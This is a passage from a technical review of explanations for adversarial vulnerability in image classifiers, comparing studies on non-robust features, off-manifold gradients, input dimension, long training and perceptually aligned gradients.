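Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in real photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is non-robust if an attacker can make this average negative by changing each image within a fixed norm limit. In the two-feature example, the average is 0.71 for x₁ and 0.95 for x₂, so the faint feature, x₂, is more useful. Under an L2 limit of ε, the averages fall to (1 − ε)/1.41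 and (0.03 − ε)/0.032, so x₂ is non-robust once ε exceeds 0.03.

This definition is so broad that it doesn't distinguish a faint pattern in the images from arbitrary behaviour off the data manifold. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on all the data. We can construct one by adding to the robust feature a function that is zero on the manifold and steep away from it, as in Li and colleagues' argument about h and h + e.

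The main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues helps to separate the two. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, then used PGD to perturb each training image so that the network assigned it to a target class, limiting the perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5. They labelled each perturbed image with its target class and trained a new network on these images alone. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the second would learn nothing from them about real images.

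With random target classes, the new network classified 63.3% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. In a harder version, the target was always the class after the true one in the list, so a network that relied on the visible content would choose the wrong class for test images. The new network still classified 43.7% of them correctly and chose the next class for only 16.2%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in unmodified images of the target class.

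Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. Nakkiran repeated the next-class version with an L-infinity attack, and the new network classified 23.7% of test images correctly and assigned 40.4% to the next class. So the visible content can outweigh the perturbation, depending on the attack. Ilyas and colleagues also report 64.4% for the next-class version on nine groups of ImageNet classes. But about 58% of the classes they used are dogs, so always answering "dog" could score nearly as well if the test set was not balanced.

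The perturbations may also have strengthened some visible features of the target class. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy with random targets. This strengthening can't explain the next-class result, where the visible features mostly point to the wrong class. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* proposes instead that the second network learns to imitate the first, as in distillation. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, and that a network can learn to classify real images this way only if the perturbations contain useful features.

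In another experiment, they altered the training images to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Standard training on these images gave an accuracy of 85.4% and a robust accuracy of 48.2% under an L2 limit of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for standard training on the original images. Changing the data alone can therefore make a network much more robust, although the effect shrinks under stronger attacks. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, robust accuracy was 42.2% under an L-infinity limit of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%.

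None of these experiments measured the variance of the images along the features involved, so non-robust features don't necessarily have low variance. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are small parts of the same patterns that robust features capture. If so, it may be hard to remove the non-robust features without damaging the robust ones.

### The directions that networks classify by

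Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found a close link between accuracy and vulnerability by studying the network's decision boundaries. For each class, they moved many images to the boundary, measured how sharply it curved in each direction, and averaged the results. Steps along the most sharply curved directions affected most images in the same way. For example, adding a mild diamond pattern made one CIFAR-10 network classify a deer and many other images as frogs.

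They then projected the images onto subspaces spanned by some of these directions. In many cases, a fairly small number of the most curved directions preserved most of the network's accuracy, while the flattest directions preserved little. The subspaces most useful for classification also contained the largest share of adversarial perturbations. Jetley and colleagues conclude that networks are most vulnerable along the directions they use to classify.

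This is partly true by construction, since a network's output can change only along directions to which it is sensitive. But these directions helped to classify new images, which they would not have done if they had mattered only because of leftover weights.

The evidence that the directions are faint is weaker. Jetley and colleagues found that an attack confined to a subspace succeeded with small perturbations once the subspace was large enough for a person to recognise images projected onto it. The vulnerable subspaces therefore contained large-scale visible content as well as any faint features.

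### Training time and the cost of removing directions

If training creates the off-manifold gradient, its share should grow as training continues. In the two-feature example, gradient descent starts from zero and first moves the weights along (1, 0.03), so almost all of the gradient initially lies along the broad feature. Further training turns the gradient towards (1, 300). The PCA proportion on CIFAR-10 also rises at first and then declines, which leftover weights would not explain.

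But a network can become more fragile during training even when the data contain no faint predictive features. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 images that were either all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and gave about 10% of them the wrong label. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. By the time it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, changes of 0.01 made it misclassify almost every test image. Nakkiran attributes this to the steep changes in output that the network needed in order to memorise the wrong labels.

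If off-manifold directions help to predict the label, removing them should also lower accuracy. In the two-feature example, removing x₂ lowers the best possible accuracy from 99.92% to 84.1%, whereas removing a direction that contains only leftover weights does not lower it. Li and colleagues removed low-variance directions from the training images, and their networks did lose accuracy.

Jetley and colleagues removed fine detail from ImageNet photographs by shrinking them from 227 to 100 pixels on each side and enlarging them again. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, fell from 57.75% to 48.1%. Perturbations designed for the original network, which had fooled it on every image, succeeded on 41.65%. Scaling them up tenfold, to still only about 1.5% of the image's norm, raised this to 88.3%. So removing detail reduced accuracy without removing the vulnerability. However,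 some of the accuracy loss may have occurred because AlexNet had not been trained on blurred photographs.

### Transfer between networks

A perturbation should often work on a second network if it exploits predictive features of the data, but rarely if it exploits leftover weights.

Nakkiran attacked a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested the perturbations on another ResNet18 trained from new random weights. An attack counted as a success only if the network chose the attacker's target class. Nakkiran also designed an attack that fooled the first network while ten others still classified the images correctly. He then repeated the next-class relabelling experiment with both kinds of perturbation.

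| Attack | Norm | Success on first network | Success on new network | Test accuracy after training on relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Designed not to transfer | L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD | L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Designed not to transfer | L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Leftover weights do not easily explain the PGD results. The L2 perturbations were up to 2.5 long. If the gradients of the two networks had a cosine of 0.04, as in the earlier example with 752 surplus dimensions, a perturbation of length 2.5 would affect the second network only as much as one of length 0.1 along that network's own gradient. That is a third of the average distance that Shamir and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial examples.

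A new network learned nothing useful about real images from perturbations that didn't transfer, which supports the link between transfer and predictive features. Similarly, Ilyas and colleagues found that, of five architectures, those that learned most from a ResNet-50's relabelled adversarial examples were also fooled most often by its adversarial examples.

However, the attack designed not to transfer still succeeded almost every time on the first network. So perturbations specific to one network are easy to find, even if PGD does not usually produce them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed that predictive features cause all adversarial examples.

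Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the two kinds of perturbation are. They measured how much each successful perturbation changed the average output of four other networks, trained from different random initial weights. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between unmodified images of the two classes. A value near 0 means that the perturbation hardly affected the other networks. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the value was below 0.1 for 64.3% of successful perturbations at an L-infinity limit of 1/255, for 39.6% at 3/255, and for 0.2% at 8/255. They conclude that the smallest perturbations mostly exploit flaws specific to one network and that larger ones exploit features that networks share.

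But a low value does not prove that a perturbation points in a direction specific to one network, because a tiny step could move every network towards the same wrong class and change the answer of only the one whose boundary is closest. Stronger evidence for two separate weaknesses comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It reduced the share of low values at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at about 0.013 per pixel value.

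Nakkiran describes the gradient as the sum of an on-manifold part, which contains features, and a random off-manifold part. Li and colleagues instead place the predictive features in the off-manifold part. The two accounts may be compatible, because a faint texture can be tangent to the manifold and still count as off-manifold when measured with PCA. Nakkiran did not measure how much of either kind of perturbation was off-manifold.

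Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, take a view close to Nakkiran's. They treat the off-manifold parts of a perturbation as specific to the network it was made for, and argue that these parts make the perturbation transfer poorly to other networks. They made perturbations for a ResNet-50 using a method meant to suppress the off-manifold parts, then tested them on 12 ImageNet networks, including several vision transformers. With this method, the average success rate across 16 versions of the attack rose from 22.5% to 39.3%.

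If faint features shared by all networks were the main reason for transfer, suppressing them should have lowered the success rate. The full method raised it instead, but it also changes the attack's starting point. For plain PGD, the success rate rose from 15.2% to 28.6% with both changes, but only to 20.2% with just the step meant to suppress off-manifold parts. By default, that step only resizes the image, which removes fine detail whether or not it lies on the manifold. The target networks also had different architectures from the ResNet-50, so they may have learned different faint features from the same photographs.

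## Third explanation: surplus dimensions and slow learning

Training can build up off-manifold weights even when the off-manifold directions add no visible detail to the images. Haldar and colleagues prove this for images that form clusters, each shifted slightly out of the subspace that contains the signal. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability follows from the dimension gap, and that it should get worse when images gain pixels but no content. A companion paper adds that networks learn low-variance directions very slowly, so ordinary training ends long before the decision boundary converges.

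### Clusters with small offsets

In this model, an image begins as a signal of d numbers near the centre of one of k clusters, and all images in a cluster have the same label. A fixed matrix maps the signal into a d-dimensional subspace of the D-dimensional pixel space. Every image in cluster r then receives a little noise of its own and the same random offset ζᵣ, whose D entries have standard deviation τ.

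The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network trained until convergence. At that point, each hidden unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images. Haldar and colleagues split this vector into a part inside the signal subspace, which they call authentic weights, and a perpendicular part, which they call volatile biases. The signal has no perpendicular component, so the volatile biases are a weighted sum of the offsets and the noise. For an image from cluster r, the volatile biases add almost the same amount to the unit's input whatever the signal is, just as an ordinary bias does. But an attacker can change that amount by changing the image's perpendicular coordinates.

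These weights do not depend on the initial ones, so Haldar and colleagues reject leftover weights as the main cause of off-manifold attacks. Their account is closer to the one based on faint features. The offset identifies the cluster, and the cluster determines the label, so the offset helps to classify new images from the same clusters. A collection in which one camera took most of the cat photographs might contain such an offset. The attack in the proof moves an image along the sum of one class's offsets minus the sum of the other's, so it exploits this link between offset and label.

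### Why the L-infinity limit tends to zero

Let ℓ again be the dimension gap, and let c be the fraction of clusters that belong to the rarer class. Haldar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an off-manifold perturbation changes the classification and has an L2 norm of at most the order of

d / (c√(kℓτ²))

and an L-infinity norm of at most the order of

d√(2 ln 2ℓ) / (cℓτ).

The offsets must stay small compared with the signal, so τ² can be at most of the order of d/D. If τ² = d/D and d = 30, increasing the image size from 784 to 78,400 pixel values lowers the L-infinity bound by a factor of about 8, but the L2 bound by only 2%. The L-infinity bound tends to zero as the gap grows further.

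The difference comes mostly from spreading the same perturbation over more pixels. If a perturbation of fixed length covers D values evenly, each value changes by the length divided by √D. With a hundred times as many values, each change is a tenth as large. The theorem does not imply that the boundary keeps moving closer to the images in L2 distance.

The proof also requires a large intrinsic dimension. Even with two clusters, ℓτ² must exceed about 2,900, while Dτ² can be at most of the order of d, so d has to be in the thousands. Haldar and colleagues tested the idea outside this range, in simulations with d = 100 and 1,000 training points. They measured the attack strength needed to reduce accuracy to 10%. As D grew, the L2 norm that an off-manifold attack needed followed the predicted trend, and a smaller share of the unrestricted perturbation lay on the manifold. However, the share expected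 by chance, d/D, also falls as D grows.

In the same simulations, the L-infinity norm needed for an on-manifold attack also approached zero, because the random matrix had spread the signal over all D coordinates. So a vanishing L-infinity norm is not unique to off-manifold attacks. Increasing d instead, with D fixed at 2,000, made the network more robust.

### Estimates of the intrinsic dimension

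To show that real images have a large dimension gap, Haldar and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of several collections in three ways. Local PCA applies PCA to small neighbourhoods of images. A maximum-likelihood method uses the distances from each image to its five nearest neighbours. TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours, and relies on the probability, r^(−d) in d dimensions, that the second is more than r times as far away as the first.

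| Images | Pixel values | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
| The same, 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 12 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| The same, 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

Estimates of CIFAR-10's dimension range from 9 to 32. Local PCA gives it a much lower dimension than the handwritten digits, while the other methods give it about twice the dimension of the digits. Local PCA also gives a higher estimate for the CIFAR-10 trucks alone (16) than for the whole dataset, although a subset cannot have a higher dimension than the whole. The individual estimates are therefore unreliable, but even the highest leaves more than 3,000 surplus dimensions.

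### Grey borders and larger photographs

Haldar and colleagues then enlarged the gap in real images by adding a grey border P pixels wide to every MNIST digit. This gives each image (28 + 2P)² pixels, so a 3-pixel border raises the count from 784 to 1,156. The border leaves the distances between images unchanged. As P grew, the L2 norm needed to fool the convolutional network they trained fell and then levelled off, and the network's accuracy against attacks within a given L-infinity limit also fell. They found the same L-infinity pattern on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images.

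The border is the same grey in every image, so it contains no offset that differs between clusters, but the weights on its pixels can still act as extra biases. In a fully connected first layer, the weight on a border pixel with value 0.5 receives half the update that the unit's bias receives. An attacker who changes many border pixels at once can then change the unit's input by a large amount.

But the network changed along with the images. Its first fully connected layer has 1,568 inputs without a border and would have 4,608 with a 10-pixel border, and each extra input adds new random weights. The main results come from only ten passes through the training data, so what remains of those initial weights could still matter. Haldar and colleagues report attack strengths and accuracies, but not how much of each perturbation falls on the border, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of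 changing the images from the effect of changing the network.

For photographs, they trained ResNet18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. All reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained on larger images were more vulnerable to PGD attacks with L-infinity limits of up to 16/255. They treat resolution as a stand-in for the dimension gap because the intrinsic-dimension estimates hardly changed with it. But going from 64 to 320 pixels per side multiplies the number of pixel values by 25, so the same L-infinity limit allows a perturbation with five times the L2 norm. A network would therefore look more vulnerable at the higher resolution even if the L2 distance from its inputs to the decision boundary stayed the same.

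### Gradients that grow with the number of pixels

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) had already linked vulnerability to image size in a way that involves neither clusters nor offsets. To first order, an L-infinity attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its D derivatives. For a single unit connected to every pixel, the usual initial weights have a typical size of 1/√D, so their L1 norm is of order √D, while their L2 norm does not depend on D.

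Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, at initialization, the gradient's L1 norm grows with the square root of the number of input values in fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture. A ResNet18 input image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the initial L1 norm should be about seven times as large.

They then checked whether training removes this dependence. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel into a square block, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unperturbed images did not depend on size. With standard training, the L1 norm still grew in proportion to √D, about eightfold over the whole range. Adversarial training reduced this growth, and stopped it when strong enough.

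A network could avoid this by first averaging each block of 64 copies. Each copy would then have 1/64 of the original pixel's derivative, and the gradient's L1 norm would be the same as for the small image. Standard training does not produce this solution, although it would fit the data equally well.

Copying pixels adds almost 194,000 dimensions without adding detail or parameters, so it tests the dimension gap more cleanly than grey borders or photographs at different resolutions do. The result supports the claim that surplus dimensions alone can make a trained network more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks. However, it does not support cluster offsets as the reason, because any offset in the original image is copied too, so the copies within a block never differ.

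Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to recover their initial gradient properties away from the training images. During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and this discrepancy grew with √D. This suggestion is closer to the leftover-weight explanation, although these were convolutional networks, in which training updates nearly every weight. Networks that shrank the image by averaging neighbouring units were also somewhat more robust than networks that did so by skipping positions, though by less than the theory predicted.

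### What else changes with resolution

The largest recent experiment starts with large photographs and shrinks them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* covers 192 networks trained on images of food, vegetable seeds and the output of ten image generators, at sizes from 64 to 400 pixels per side. For each network, it reports the mean squared change per pixel value enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the table gives the square root of this figure, which is a typical change per value, and the corresponding L2 norm.

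| Images | Typical change, 64 pixels | Typical change, 400 pixels | L2 norm, 64 pixels | L2 norm, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Vegetable seeds | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Generated images | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

In a larger image, an adversarial perturbation changes each pixel value less but is longer overall. The larger images have 39 times as many values. If the typical difference per value stays the same, two images are about six times as far apart in L2 distance, so the distance to an adversarial example grows more slowly than the distance between images. Whether this counts as greater vulnerability depends on which comparison matters to the user.

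Results for standard training differ between tasks. For ResNet-50, the L2 norm rose from 0.41 to 0.91 on food but fell from 0.29 to 0.16 on generated images, where the network had to identify which generator made each picture. That task probably depends on fine traces that shrinking the images removes. If so, the larger images contain additional faint features that predict the label, and these could explain the network's greater fragility without surplus dimensions. Resolution also changes which features a convolutional network can detect, because a filter that spans a fixed number of pixels covers a smaller part of the object in a larger image.

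The study also weakens a purely geometric explanation. Some theorems imply that every classifier is vulnerable in high dimensions if the images of each class are spread smoothly over the whole range of pixel arrays. To check this condition, the researchers enclosed each class in a box aligned with its principal directions and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λD). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per side to 2.91 at 96, so each class fills a rapidly shrinking fraction of the space, and the theorem they examined gives no useful guarantee of vulnerability. The researchers leave open whether the effect of size comes from geometry, the images or the networks.

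### Slow learning in low-variance directions

Reducing the dimension with PCA has not made networks robust in practice, although it should if surplus dimensions cause vulnerability. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) try to explain why in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. They now use "off-manifold" for low-variance features, whether useful or not, and argue that gradient descent learns these features too slowly.

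Gradient descent learns slowly along low-variance directions because the curvature of the loss along a weight direction depends on the variance of the corresponding feature. It uses one step size for all directions, which must be small enough for the direction with the greatest curvature. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, so the curvatures differ by a factor of 100. A step size that corrects the first weight in one step removes only 1% of the remaining error in the second, and halving that error takes 69 steps. The number of steps grows roughly with the square of the ratio of the standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, variance drops 500-fold between the main and the lowest-variance principal directions, which suggests that training time differs by a similar factor.

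Haldar and colleagues derive this rate for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. They prove that this many steps are enough, but not that this many are always necessary.

Slow learning matters most when the classes overlap in the high-variance features. In the paper's example, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds, and only a beak distinguishes these. If a fraction ν of the data lies in the overlap, training can quickly reduce the loss to roughly ν ln 2 using the high-variance features alone. With ν = 1%, that is about 0.007, so training appears finished even though the low-variance features have hardly been learned. Without any overlap, the high-variance features are enough, and training soon reaches a robust boundary.

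Haldar and colleagues use the same argument to explain why adversarial training helps. The perturbations spread the training images out along the faint directions, which raises the variance there and speeds up learning.

### When longer training helps

This account predicts that a network becomes more robust the longer it trains. The faint-feature account can predict the opposite, because further training turns the gradient towards low-variance features. A small example shows how both can happen.

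Suppose feature x₁ is spread evenly from −0.2 to 1.8 in class +1 and from −1.8 to 0.2 in class −1, so the classes overlap slightly. Feature x₂ is always 0.1 in class +1 and −0.1 in class −1. Across both classes, the standard deviation is about 1 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. A classifier that uses x₁ alone misclassifies 10% of points. As training increases the weight on x₂, the boundary tilts, and it just separates the classes when the weights are proportional to (1, 2). With much more training, it approaches the position with the widest margin, which uses x₂ alone and is 0.1 from every point.

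The further training protects the few points near the old boundary but brings the boundary closer to most of the others. If the attacker can move each point by 0.05, the share of points the attacker can push across the boundary falls from 5.6% to zero. If the attacker can move each point by 0.2, that share rises from 22% to 100%.

The benefit is also limited in general. With two equally common classes, half the distance between the class centres along any direction is at most the overall standard deviation along it. So if training learns a direction slowly because the images hardly vary along it, the class centres cannot be far apart in that direction. In this example, gradient descent can learn x₂ because the difference between the classes gives it enough overall variance. Haldar and colleagues' rate would predict infinitely slow learning here, because it depends on the variance within each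 class, which is zero for x₂.

### Very long training and a second-order optimizer

Haldar and colleagues tested the prediction by training small convolutional networks far longer than usual. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the training loss was close to zero after about ten passes through the data, but they continued for 1,000. Robust accuracy, measured with PGD attacks, rose throughout, while ordinary accuracy stayed nearly constant.

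They also tried a second-order optimizer, which uses curvature to take larger steps in flatter directions. Calculating the exact curvature for a network takes too much computation, so they used an approximation called KFAC together with Adam, a common first-order optimizer. Measured robustness then rose much faster. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, it reached about 40% on Fashion-MNIST and 80% on MNIST, where an earlier report on standard training gave 3.5%. On CIFAR-10 they used only Adam, and after 4,000 passes robust accuracy was about 60% at the usual limit of 8/255.

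Networks with batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to each unit to a standard mean and spread, did not become more robust. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a known difference in the boundaries that such networks approach during long training. This difference may also explain why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed the opposite trend, in which training beyond the minimum of the loss slightly improved ordinary accuracy but severely damaged robustness. At least some of their networks had batch normalization, as did the ResNet18 that Nakkiran found became more fragile during training.

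### The 60% result on CIFAR-10

A robust accuracy of 60% without adversarial training would be extraordinary, since Haldar and colleagues cite earlier figures of 0% for standard training and 47.04% for a network trained on PGD examples.

Their attack was weak. It used one start per image, steps of 2/255, and only as many steps as fit within the limit, which is four steps with a limit of 8/255. Each pixel value can reach the edge of the permitted range only if every step moves it in the same direction, so the attack cannot fully correct a bad first step.

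Very long training can also leave PGD without a usable gradient. The loss gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−f) as the score f grows. L-infinity PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, so it can work with a tiny gradient. But the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about e^(−103). The computer rounds derivatives far below that to zero, which has no sign, so PGD doesn't change the image. Adam makes large scores more likely because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the weights can keep growing when the loss is almost zero. Haldar and colleagues don't report how large the scores became.

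This kind of gradient masking would produce the same pattern that their theory predicts. Measured robustness would rise slowly as the scores grew, and it could rise faster with KFAC, which takes larger steps where the loss is flat. Batch normalization would limit this rise, because it prevents growing weights in one layer from enlarging the inputs to the next. The differences between the training methods therefore do not show that the boundary has moved away from the images.

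Attacking the difference between scores instead of the loss would avoid the vanishing factor. More steps, several random starts and perturbations transferred from another network would further check the result. The 2024 paper reports none of these tests, so the 60% figure is weak evidence that long training makes a CIFAR-10 network robust.

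## Gradients of adversarially trained networks and the saliency maps they give

When displayed as an image, the input gradient of an adversarially trained network shows outlines and parts of the object, while that of a network with standard training looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues first reported this, and researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. The effect also occurs with randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over noisy copies of the image. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which studies attacks that reconstruct private training images, also finds that more robust networks generally have more recognisable structure in their gradients.

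A saliency map is a feature attribution, such as the gradient, displayed as an image. If robust networks have clear saliency maps because their gradients lie on the data manifold, that strengthens the link between off-manifold gradients and adversarial vulnerability. Even then, a clear map may not describe its network better than a noisy map does.

### Distances to a learned manifold

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, by Kim, Seo and Jeon, proposes that robust networks have clearer gradients because adversarial training brings the gradients closer to the image manifold. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With standard training, the networks reached 98.6%, 90.6% and 73.6% accuracy. For each dataset, they also trained a generative autoencoder with a latent code of 10 numbers (128 for CIFAR-10). They estimated how far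 an adversarial example was from the manifold by measuring its distance from the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.

On all three datasets, adversarial examples for the adversarially trained networks were closer to the manifold than those for the standard networks. Training against stronger attacks brought them even closer.

This evidence about gradients is indirect, because the perturbation may not follow the gradient at the original image. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, the test attacks could move an image by up to 12 in L2 norm, while the strongest L2 training on CIFAR-10 used a limit of 1.6. The gradient can change a lot over such a distance. Kim and colleagues also compared the distances only with those of unmodified images, not with those of random perturbations, so we can't tell how either kind of network compares with chance. Bordt and colleagues' tangent-space measurements, which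 rose with adversarial training, support the same conclusion more directly.

### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, express the idea in terms of noise. Let P be the projection onto the tangent space at an image x, let u be random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, and let u_off = u − Pu be its off-manifold part. A score f is off-manifold robust with constant ρ if

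E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ,

where E is the average over the noise. A small ρ means that the off-manifold part of the noise causes little of the change in the score. They define the alignment of the gradient g by its off-manifold share:

‖g − Pg‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ.

Their first theorem is that the two ratios become equal as σ tends to zero. For small noise, the score changes by g·u, and its average squared change is σ²‖g‖². Only the off-manifold part of g contributes to g·u_off, so the average square of g·u_off is σ²‖g − Pg‖². Dividing one by the other cancels σ². So if a network is much less sensitive to the off-manifold part of small noise than to the noise as a whole, its gradient lies approximately in the tangent space.

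The theorem does not explain why robust training would produce such a network. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this, but offer an argument based on gradient-norm regularization, which adds λ‖g‖² to the training loss. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of g are perpendicular, so the penalty is the sum of their separate penalties. A network needs some on-manifold gradient to distinguish the training images, so shrinking that part eventually raises the classification loss. If the images lie exactly on the manifold, shrinking the off-manifold part does not raise that loss. The penalty is therefore much easier to reduce off the manifold than along it, even though it weights all directions equally.

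They also point to the effect of weight decay on linear classifiers, which is the same as in Melamed and colleagues' second remedy. Both arguments are weaker for photographs, where removing the network's response to faint predictive features reduces accuracy.

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) provides evidence that adversarial training can make a network less sensitive in directions that the training perturbations hardly use. These perturbations consisted almost entirely of low frequencies, but the distance to the decision boundary increased most in high-frequency directions.

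### The optimal classifier and the signal manifold

What would the gradient of a perfect classifier look like? A Bayes-optimal classifier knows the probability density p(x | i) of the images in each class i, and gives every class its true probability. If the classes are equally common, its gradient is

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j).

Srinivas and colleagues argue that every term on the right is tangent to the data manifold, so the gradient on the left must be tangent too.

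They then divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The distractor is the largest set of pixels that are independent of the label, such as the background when cats and dogs appear in the same variety of places. The distractor part of ∇log p(x | j) is the same vector d for every class, so in the formula above it becomes d − Σⱼ p(j | x) d, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The optimal gradient therefore lies on what they call the signal manifold, the part of the data manifold that carries information about the label. (Bell's signal manifold is different.) They hypothesize that people find a gradient meaningful if and only if it lies on the signal manifold.

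The claim that every term is tangent needs qualification because, if all images lie exactly on a manifold, the density has no defined gradient across it. Srinivas and colleagues therefore assume a slightly noisy version of the data, which has a density everywhere, but the optimal gradient then depends on the noise. In the earlier example with one broad and one faint feature, 99.999% of the optimal gradient's squared length lay along the faint one. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both features lowers this share to 90%, and a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers it to 2%. The optimal gradient can therefore resemble that of a standard network or a robust one, depending on the noise.

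Some datasets also have no distractor. In MNIST, the whole digit helps to predict the label and the background is blank. In a large dataset with very different classes, the background usually helps to predict the class too. Even an optimal gradient would not pick out a small, recognisable part of such images.

### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested these ideas with ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds. They used gradient-norm regularization, randomized smoothing, a penalty on output changes under noise, and L2 adversarial training, each at a range of strengths. An autoencoder provided a 128-dimensional tangent space for each image. They then moved images by random steps of a fixed length, either within the tangent space or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the output changed.

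The methods gave similar results, which they divide into three regimes.

| Regime | Response to off-manifold steps | Response to on-manifold steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | larger than on-manifold | about constant | high |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | smaller than on-manifold | about constant | still high |
| Excessive robustness | small | falling | falling steeply |

A network can cross the boundary between the first two regimes and enter the Bayes-aligned regime while its gradient is still almost entirely off-manifold. There are 2,944 off-manifold directions but only 128 on-manifold ones, so the responses to on- and off-manifold steps of equal length are equal, to first order, when the gradient's on-manifold share is at its chance value of 128/3,072, or 4.2%. At that point, ρ is still about 0.96. The off-manifold part of ordinary noise matters less than the on-manifold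 part only once the gradient's on-manifold share exceeds 50%.

To score perceptual alignment, they compared each gradient with one from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Subtracting the original image from the denoised one and dividing by the noise variance gives an estimate of ∇log p(x), the direction in which the image becomes more probable. They measured the similarity of the two gradients with LPIPS, which compares how strongly two images activate the units of AlexNet and agrees well with human judgements of similarity.

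On CIFAR-10, the similarity increased with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined. On ImageNet, it also increased with robustness. Srinivas and colleagues trained some excessively robust networks on ImageNet images of 64 × 64 pixels, and for these the similarity declined, as it had on CIFAR-10.

The diffusion gradient is only a stand-in for the optimal classifier's gradient. The noise level was chosen before the comparison to make the diffusion gradient look best, so a high score means that a network's gradient resembles one already selected for its appearance.

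Another difficulty is that they used gradients of the raw class scores, which the network then turns into probabilities. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function c(x) to every raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇c to every raw-score gradient. The 2026 paper argues that robust classifiers resist such changes because the attacks used in training depend on their gradients. That argument applies to gradients of the loss but not to this example, because adding c(x) changes neither the loss nor any attack based on it. The similarity scores therefore depend partly on something that the network's predictions do not determine.

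Srinivas and colleagues also tested the signal manifold on images with a known distractor, a letter A placed above or below each MNIST digit. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This supports their hypothesis, although a fixed letter is much simpler than the background of a photograph.

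Salvatore and colleagues found much less alignment in images far from the data. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network assigned the image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. They then compared the main directions of variation among these images with the principal directions of real photographs. The two sets of directions aligned no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones. For a few classes, the most robust networks produced recognisable horses, dogs or deer, but most of the resulting images looked like noise. A network whose gradients show object parts at real photographs therefore hasn't necessarily learned the whole manifold.

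### Sparse gradients without a manifold

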